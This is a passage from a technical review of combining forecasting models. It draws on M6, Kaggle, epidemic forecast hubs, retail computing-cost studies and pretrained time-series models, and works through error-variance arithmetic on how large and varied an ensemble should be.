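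*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) compared teams with a benchmark that gave every group a probability of 20%. The benchmark scored 0.160 on the ranked probability score, where lower is better. Only 38 of 163 teams beat it overall, and only three beat it in all twelve periods.

The average team scored 0.179, about 12% worse than the benchmark. Yet when Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of all 138 teams that had not simply copied the benchmark, the combined forecast beat the benchmark. The ranked probability score is a type of squared error, so Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition applies. Disagreement between the teams must therefore have made the combined score more than 0.019 better than the average team's.

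Part of that gain probably came from correcting overconfidence. Even for the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, outcomes they considered very likely happened less often than they expected.

Suppose a share is equally likely to land in any of the five groups. One team gives the top group a probability of 60% and the other four 10% each, while another team gives the bottom group 60% and the other four 10% each. Each team has an expected score of 0.22, but the average of their forecasts has an expected score of 0.17. Neither team knows anything useful, and averaging helps only by bringing the forecast closer to the benchmark, which has an expected score of 0.16. The average of all 138 teams' forecasts scored better than 0.16, so the teams probably had some useful information between them.

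Averages of the forecasts from the top 5%, 10% or 15% of teams beat the best single team. But Makridakis and colleagues used the final results to pick these teams, which no forecaster could have done in advance. The teams in the top 5% produced accurate forecasts with different approaches. Four relied on time series models, three on machine learning and one partly or wholly on human judgement, while another did not describe its method clearly enough to classify. These numbers are too small to compare the approaches.

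### Six Kaggle competitions

*Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviews six of the business forecasting competitions that Kaggle hosted before M5. Four of the six concerned retail sales.

| Competition | Series | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 | Several time series and statistical models |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 | A smooth baseline, with a regression for departures from it |
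| Rossmann store sales, 2015 | 1,115 | XGBoost models with different training data and inputs |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | about 145,000 | Neural networks of one design |
| Corporación Favorita grocery sales, 2018 | about 210,000 | LightGBM and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks |

Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that ensembles won all six competitions and that no method dominated. The first conclusion needs some qualification, because the winner of the stormy-weather competition used one model to correct another rather than combining alternative forecasts of the same quantity. That entry also beat several ensembles of machine-learning models that were more complex. Only the two 2018 winners combined boosted trees with neural networks.

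The gains from combining models were modest in the competitions for which Bojer and Meldgaard report them. The winner of the 2014 competition would still have won with just one of the models in the ensemble. In the Rossmann competition, the winner's combination of XGBoost models was about 5% more accurate than the best single model.

Small gains from combining models can decide a competition, because the leading entries are often very close. In the Favorita competition, the winner's error was 40% of the seasonal-naive forecast's error, while the 50th-placed team's was 41%. Ensembles could therefore win many competitions even if combining models improves accuracy only slightly.

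Mixing model families was common in the Favorita competition. Of the 13 teams in the top 25 that described their methods, nine used both boosted trees and neural networks. But the teams in second and fourth place used only neural networks. In the restaurant competition, entries that used recurrent or convolutional networks finished about 2% behind the winner, and teams used neural networks mainly to add diversity to ensembles. The winner also used neural networks, but Bojer and Meldgaard do not report how much the networks contributed.

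The leading family of models changed between competitions. Conventional time series methods did best in the 2014 competition. In the Wikipedia competition, which had a huge number of series and no useful outside variables, neural networks took six of the top eight places. In the restaurant competition, which had less than 1% as many series, boosted trees generally did slightly better. Statistical models could still come close, as one did on the Wikipedia data, finishing eighth and about 6% behind the winner.

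Bojer and Meldgaard believe the characteristics of the data explain much of this pattern. But XGBoost came out only after the 2014 competition, so nobody can tell whether statistical methods would win that competition today.

Before M5 took place, they also correctly predicted that boosted trees, neural networks and ensembles would do well. They expected the leading ensembles to contain both trees and neural networks, but among the top three, only the second-place ensemble did.

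A single model family also did well in another competition, on buildings' energy use. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that the fifth-placed team used only LightGBM, unlike the other winning teams. That team had been 23rd on the public leaderboard, so its final place depended heavily on which data the organisers used for scoring.

### Epidemic forecast hubs

In M4 and on Kaggle, ensembles might do well because skilled teams prefer to combine models. That cannot explain an ensemble's success in the epidemic forecast hubs, where the organisers combine the teams' forecasts.

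The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from research groups in April 2020 and combined them in real time, first with an equal-weight average and later with a median. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared this combined forecast with 27 individual models on deaths up to October 2021.

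The ensemble's forecasts were the most consistently accurate. The ensemble was seldom the best for a particular place and week, but it usually ranked in the top half. The individual models' accuracy varied a lot between periods, places and horizons, and about a third did no better than a naive baseline. A public health agency that cannot tell which model will be best next month may find this consistency more useful than a model that occasionally ranks first.

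The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a similar project for influenza, called FluSight. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) evaluated its forecasts of hospital admissions over two seasons.

| Season | Ensemble's place | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2nd | 6 of 23 |
| 2022–23 | 5th | 12 of 18 |

In the first season, most models did worse than the baseline, but the ensemble still came second. This resembles M6, where the average team did worse than the benchmark but averaging the teams' forecasts beat it. In the second season, more of the models were good, and four of them beat the ensemble. Mathis and colleagues also found that the ensemble performed poorly when admissions changed rapidly.

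An earlier FluSight season provides some evidence that trained weights help. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) describe how four teams combined 21 models for the 2017–18 season, with weights based on accuracy in past seasons. Their ensemble did better on average than each of its members and came second in that year's challenge. It also beat a plain average of all the models submitted to the challenge. But the two ensembles contained different models, so the weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

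Google researchers reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) that their system had produced 14 models that beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble at forecasting hospital admissions. But they tested the models on past data, while the hub had made its forecasts in real time.

### Variety as distinct from averaging

M6 and the epidemic hubs provide the best evidence for averaging, because the organisers combined the forecasts themselves. They provide much less evidence for variety. None of these evaluations isolated its effect, which would require comparing an average of models from several families with an average of equally many, equally accurate models from one family.

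An ensemble can win with models from a single family, as in the M5, Rossmann and Wikipedia competitions. The winners varied their models by changing the training data, inputs, forecasting strategy or random starting point. If one family suits a dataset much better than the others, varying models within that family may be a better use of effort than adding weaker models from other families.

The main argument for using varied model families is that the leading methods changed from one competition to the next. In M4, a forecaster using only pure machine-learning models would probably have lost to an average of three forms of exponential smoothing. Entering M5 with only the kinds of base model that had done best in M4 would have meant using mostly statistical methods and no LightGBM.

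The competition results support keeping several model families in the portfolio when future datasets may be of different kinds, even if the final forecast for any one dataset uses only one family. In M5, a good combiner might have given nearly all the weight to LightGBM, but only if LightGBM was already among the candidates.

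## How large and how varied a portfolio should be

The case for a larger portfolio assumes that the gain in accuracy justifies the extra computing time and the extra combination weights to estimate. Each added model usually improves accuracy less than the one before, and it helps very little if its errors resemble those of the models already included.

### Why near-copies add little

Suppose n models are unbiased and equally accurate. Each model's errors have variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv, so

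$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The first term, rv, is error that all the models share, so averaging more of them cannot remove it. The table uses v = 1.

| Number of models | Error variance at r = 0.5 | Error variance at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.920 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.910 |
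| 50 | 0.510 | 0.902 |

Two models with a correlation of 0.5 are better than any number with a correlation of 0.9. At either correlation, two models give half the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

Suppose a forecaster has room for ten models, and the correlation is 0.9 between models of the same family and 0.5 between models of different families.

| Portfolio | Error variance |
|---|---|
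| Ten models from one family | 0.910 |
| One model from each of two families | 0.750 |
| Five models from each of two families | 0.710 |
| Two models from each of five families | 0.590 |
| One model from each of ten families | 0.550 |

Two models from different families do much better than ten from the same one. A model from another family can be worth adding even if it is considerably less accurate. If the portfolio has five models from one family, adding an equally accurate sixth from that family lowers the error variance from 0.920 to 0.917. Instead adding a model from another family with an error variance of 2.25 lowers it to 0.910, even with equal weights.

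Different models can still have highly correlated errors. If a shop's sales vary randomly from day to day, every model misses by that random amount. When this noise makes up 90% of each model's error variance, the correlation is 0.9 even if their remaining errors are unrelated. In that case, no portfolio can improve much on a single good model.

### Choosing the members

Forecasters can choose portfolio members by accuracy alone, by accuracy and diversity, by greedy addition, or by starting with every candidate and dropping the weak and redundant ones. These rules can give very different results. Suppose candidates A, B, C and D have error variances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0. A and B are nearly copies of each other, with an error correlation of 0.95, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.4. The table gives the error variance of an equal-weight average.

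| Rule | Members | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the most accurate model | A | 1.000 |
| Keep everything | A, B, C, D | 1.023 |
| Take the two most accurate | A, B | 1.023 |
| Take the two that differ most | C, D | 1.781 |
| Drop the weak model | A, B, C | 0.807 |
| Drop the weak model and the near-copy | A, C | 0.803 |

Choosing two models by accuracy alone is slightly worse than using A by itself, and choosing by difference alone is far worse. Greedy selection on squared error avoids both mistakes because it scores each candidate by the ensemble's error once that candidate is added. It would pick A, then C, then A again, for an error variance of 0.792. The score that Li and colleagues describe, which subtracts part of the models' disagreement from their average error, also accounts for both accuracy and difference.

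Near-copies also make fitted weights unstable, as Radchenko and colleagues found. Take two models whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.95. Equal weights give an error variance of 1.075, and dropping the weaker model gives 1.000. The best weights, 1.38 and −0.38, give 0.983, but a forecaster has to estimate them, which adds variance. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives this added variance as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Under the assumptions of the earlier two-model examples, estimated weights beat dropping the weaker model only after about 60 past periods.

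Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one prunes such models automatically, because the weaker near-copy gets a weight of zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* explains why this can help, using a 2003 result by Jagannathan and Ma. The constraint has the same effect as reducing the excluded model's variance and covariances, then finding the best weights with negative weights allowed. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the weaker model was −0.235. Forbidding negative weights is equivalent to assuming a correlation of about 0.735 and a slightly smaller variance for the weaker model, which makes its best weight exactly zero. This correction helps if the estimated correlation was too high by chance.

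### How many weights the data can support

Error in estimating the weights also limits how large a portfolio should be. With N independent validation values, fitting unrestricted weights for n models multiplies the expected error variance by about (N − 1)/(N − n). The table applies this to equally accurate models with N = 100.

| Number of models | Expected error variance at r = 0.5 | Expected error variance at r = 0.9 |
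|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.953 |
| 9 | 0.604 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 0.650 | 1.120 |

The best portfolio size is nine models when the correlation between them is 0.5, but only three when it is 0.9. With ten near-copies, the error in estimating the weights cancels the whole benefit of combining them. Equal weights would avoid this error, and non-negative weights would reduce it. A dataset with thousands of series may have tens of thousands of validation values, in which case computing time usually limits portfolio size more than estimation error does.

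### What larger ensembles cost in retail

In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) measured accuracy and computing time on two retail datasets. One was the Walmart data from the M5 competition, and the other was weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers, from the 2024 VN1 competition. Zanotti kept only the series with enough history and tested the forecasts over a full year.

The study used eight models on M5 and ten on VN1, all trained across many series. They included linear regression, boosted trees and several neural networks. Each ensemble was an equal-weight average of two to five models, chosen for either accuracy or speed. The table compares the accuracy-based ensembles with the best single model, which was XGBoost on M5 and a multi-layer perceptron, a simple neural network, on VN1. Point error is the root mean squared scaled error, which is similar to MASE but penalises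 large misses more heavily. Quantile error is a scaled quantile loss over 14 levels.

| Models combined | M5 point error | M5 quantile error | M5 hours | VN1 point error | VN1 quantile error | VN1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 | 1.554 | 0.806 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 | 1.478 | 0.826 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.248 | 19.8 | 1.523 | 0.867 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 | 1.530 | 0.926 | 7.9 |
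| 5 | 0.748 | 0.242 | 30.6 | 1.550 | 1.013 | 8.0 |

These results are more mixed than Zanotti's conclusion that ensembles consistently improve accuracy. On M5, XGBoost alone had a lower point error than every ensemble. The best ensemble quantile error was 2% lower than XGBoost's but took six times as long to compute. On VN1, combining two models reduced the point error by 5% and took a little over twice as long, but the single network had the best quantile error. The comparison probably also favours the ensembles, because Zanotti appears to have chosen their members by accuracy in the test period.

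The variance formula helps explain the difference between the datasets. If we treat the point errors as standard deviations, the two-model results imply an error correlation of about 0.97 on M5 and 0.65 on VN1. These estimates are rough because each figure is an average over thousands of series. The M5 models, XGBoost and LightGBM, were both boosted trees, and daily sales of single products are also very noisy. The VN1 models were neural networks of different designs.

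Larger ensembles were mostly a poor use of computing time. On VN1, adding a fourth model, a random forest, multiplied the time by eight and made both errors worse. Choosing models by speed alone was risky, because it worked on M5 but not on VN1. On M5, the four fastest models had a quantile error of 0.242 in 15.2 hours, matching the five most accurate in half the time. On VN1, averaging the two fastest, linear regression and XGBoost, gave a point error of 5.694, compared with 1.898 for XGBoost alone, because linear regression did extremely badly.

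Zanotti recommends ensembles of two or three models and suggests retraining them about once a month. Retraining less often can save even more than dropping models from the ensemble. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, paying $3.50 per hour of computing, Zanotti estimates that the average ensemble would cost about $2.25 million with weekly retraining on M5-like data, more than three times as much as the average single model. Training the ensemble only once would cut the cost to about $500,000 and raise the error of point forecasts by less than 2%, although quantile forecasts would lose more accuracy.

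### When the candidates are very uneven

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *REATS* of how badly equal weights can do when the members differ greatly in accuracy. They combined four small neural networks on eight public datasets, forecasting 96 steps ahead. The table gives mean squared errors for two of the networks, CARD and PDF, and for combinations of all four using equal weights and fitted weights. The fitted weights were non-negative, based on the training data and fixed for each dataset.

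| Forecast | Mean of eight datasets | ETTm2 | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.2111 | 0.1147 | 0.0667 | 0.4372 |
| PDF | 0.5337 | 0.0729 | 2.1738 | 0.8325 |
| Equal weights | 0.3173 | 0.1892 | 0.8353 | 0.1926 |
| Fitted weights | 0.1352 | 0.0740 | 0.0859 | 0.2072 |

CARD had the lowest average error of the four networks. PDF's average error was more than twice as high, yet it was the most accurate network on five of the eight datasets, so keeping only CARD would have discarded the model that was usually better. Combining the networks with equal weights did 50% worse than CARD alone, while fitted weights did 36% better.

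Most of the benefit of fitted weights came from finding the right model for each dataset. Choosing the best network for each dataset in hindsight would have given an average error of 0.163. Except on the weather data, fitted weights were no better than this choice.

On the weather data, all four networks did badly, but averaging them worked very well. The average correlation between their errors, weighted towards the less accurate networks, was only about 0.02, so the errors mostly cancelled. This correlation can be calculated from mean squared errors. Sixteen times the mean squared error of the equal-weight average, minus the sum of the four networks' mean squared errors, gives the part due to shared errors. Dividing that part by the value it would have if the networks' errors were perfectly correlated gives the average correlation.

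Some of the unevenness is probably due to failed training rather than ordinary weakness in the models. PDF's error on the traffic data was more than 30 times CARD's, and a fourth network, TimeXer, had an error about 12 times the best model's on another dataset. Removing or retraining such a model is a better first step than relying on the combiner to give it no weight.

Zhang and colleagues' own method trains a small language model to set the weights from a description of each series. It lowered the average error further, from 0.1352 to 0.1080. But about 86% of the improvement came from the weather data, so the result is weak evidence that weights for each series help in general.

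### Do strong pretrained models make variety unnecessary?

A pretrained model has already learned from many kinds of data, which may leave less for other models to add. Several pretrained models may also make similar mistakes. They often learn from the same public collections, and Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* that the models' designs have converged on the transformer. The survey concludes that choosing among pretrained models is most useful when their strengths are complementary.

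Zhang and colleagues also combined four pretrained models: Moirai, MOMENT, Time-MoE and TimesFM. The same calculation gives average error correlations of about 0.73 to 0.85 on six of the eight datasets, but 0.61 on the weather data and 0.43 on the traffic data, where MOMENT was far less accurate than the others. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging four equally accurate models would lower their error variance by 15%, so combining pretrained models can still help.

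These correlations do not show that overlapping training data made the errors similar, because the errors also share noise that no model could predict. They are no higher than the average correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 that Fracarolli and Riezler found in a mixed portfolio, though on very different data. A better test would compare pretrained models that share training data with ones that do not, on datasets that none of them had seen.

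As with the small networks, equal weights were not enough. The plain average of the four pretrained models had an error of 0.1902, compared with 0.1753 for Time-MoE, the best single model. Weights fitted on validation data lowered the average's error to 0.1597, about 9% below Time-MoE's. Das and colleagues' equal-weight mixture of six pretrained models did slightly better than its best member, but four of the six were versions of Moirai.

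Khwaja and colleagues built a larger ensemble from ten pretrained models. Five were different sizes of their own Toto 2.0, and the others were Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, FlowState and PatchTST-FM. Following FFORMA, they used XGBoost to set the models' weights from the features of each input window. They trained a separate set of trees for each of 20 combinations of data frequency and horizon length.

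The ensemble ranked first on every GIFT-Eval measure, tying with another system on average CRPS. But Khwaja and colleagues trained its combiner on the benchmark's training split, so comparing it with pretrained models that hadn't used that data would exaggerate the benefit of combining. A fairer comparison is with the largest Toto model after it was fine-tuned partly on the same split. That single model came second by average rank and third by average score, so much of the ensemble's lead over ordinary pretrained models may have come from the extra training data.

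The five Toto models together received 39% of the weight, Chronos-2 received 32%, and the other four models shared the remaining 29%. Khwaja and colleagues emphasise the Toto family's large share, but it averages only about 8% per model. Chronos-2's large weight may partly reflect the variety it adds, since the base Toto models learned only from synthetic series and Datadog's internal monitoring data. But when models are similar, their weights are a poor guide to what each one contributes.

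A portfolio can get its variety from versions of one model rather than from separately developed models. Xie and colleagues describe *Chroma*, a 2026 project that fine-tuned one base model into a bank of small specialists. Selecting or combining these specialists gave competitive accuracy with far fewer active parameters than one large model. The amount of computation depends on the method, because selection may run one model per forecast while a full ensemble runs them all. Xie and colleagues point out that papers report computation inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell when the extra accuracy justifies the extra computation.

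### Adding older model families to pretrained ones

Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested a mixed ensemble on five years of daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The pretrained models almost certainly had not seen this data. Neupane fixed the ensemble's seven members before looking at any test results:

- an automatic version of exponential smoothing (ETS)
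- two boosted-tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost
- two neural networks trained on the homes' data, N-HiTS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer
- two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

The ensemble averaged the models' quantile forecasts with equal weights. Neupane made forecasts from 48 weekly starting points over about a year. The table gives geometric mean MASE relative to the seasonal-naive forecast.

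| Forecast | Next day | Days 1 to 7 | Days 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| ETS | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| Average of the seven members' errors | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Mixed ensemble | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.799 |

The mixed ensemble did not clearly beat the best pretrained model. Chronos-2 was significantly better than the ensemble on CRPS for next-day forecasts, and the two were tied for week-long forecasts. For 30-day forecasts, the ensemble was about 1% better than TimesFM-2.5 on MASE. A second ensemble, which also used weather data, had the best average rank over 30 days, but its lead over the pretrained models was not statistically significant.

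Combining the models helped more at longer horizons, where six of the seven members were also closer in accuracy, though the Temporal Fusion Transformer fell further behind. For the next day, the ensemble's error was 2.2% below the average member's, but Chronos-2's was 3.3% below. Over 30 days, the ensemble's error was 3.0% below the average member's, and the best member's was only 2.0% below. The boosted trees were among the weaker members for the next day but nearly matched the pretrained models over 30 days.

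These results do not show that the older families caused the gain at 30 days. Neupane did not test an average of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 alone, which might have done as well as all seven models. Equal weighting gave these two pretrained models only two sevenths of the weight, so fitted weights might have improved the next-day forecasts. The test covers one city and one year, and the start of the heating season caused a sudden error that every model shared.

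Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds for all 48 weekly rounds of forecasts. The ensemble took 21 minutes, about 150 times as long, though only about 26 seconds per round. The difference hardly matters for 38 homes, but it could matter a lot for a utility with millions of meters.

Fracarolli and Riezler's hospital data provides stronger evidence for a mixed portfolio. Boosted trees became the best single model when they were added to a portfolio that already had two pretrained models, so the pretrained models had not made them obsolete for this data. Fitted ensembles did better still.

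### When to use fewer models

A single pretrained model is often the best choice for a new product or a new group of customers, because there is too little history to compare candidates or fit weights. AutoGluon recommends Chronos-2 as a default when there is little or no training data, though the library also lets users combine it with classical models and neural networks. Using one model alone is also sensible if it is much more accurate than the others and the only alternative is an equally weighted average.

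With more data, a forecaster can begin with the strongest model and add one from a different family. The second model is worth keeping if it lowers error on later validation windows by more than chance would explain and the improvement is worth more than the cost of running it. For Zanotti's hypothetical retailer, the average ensemble costs at least $1.5 million more than the average single model, so it would need to save at least that much through fewer lost sales and less excess stock.

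A forecaster can keep a large portfolio but a small ensemble by testing many models occasionally and running only the best few between tests. In Zanotti's M5 experiment, running all eight models with weekly retraining would have taken about 49 hours over the year. If each retraining round took equally long, running XGBoost every week and testing the other seven models once a quarter would have taken about 8 hours, or about 21 hours with five validation windows for each quarterly test. This approach keeps other model families available if the data changes, but the forecaster can miss a change that happens between tests.
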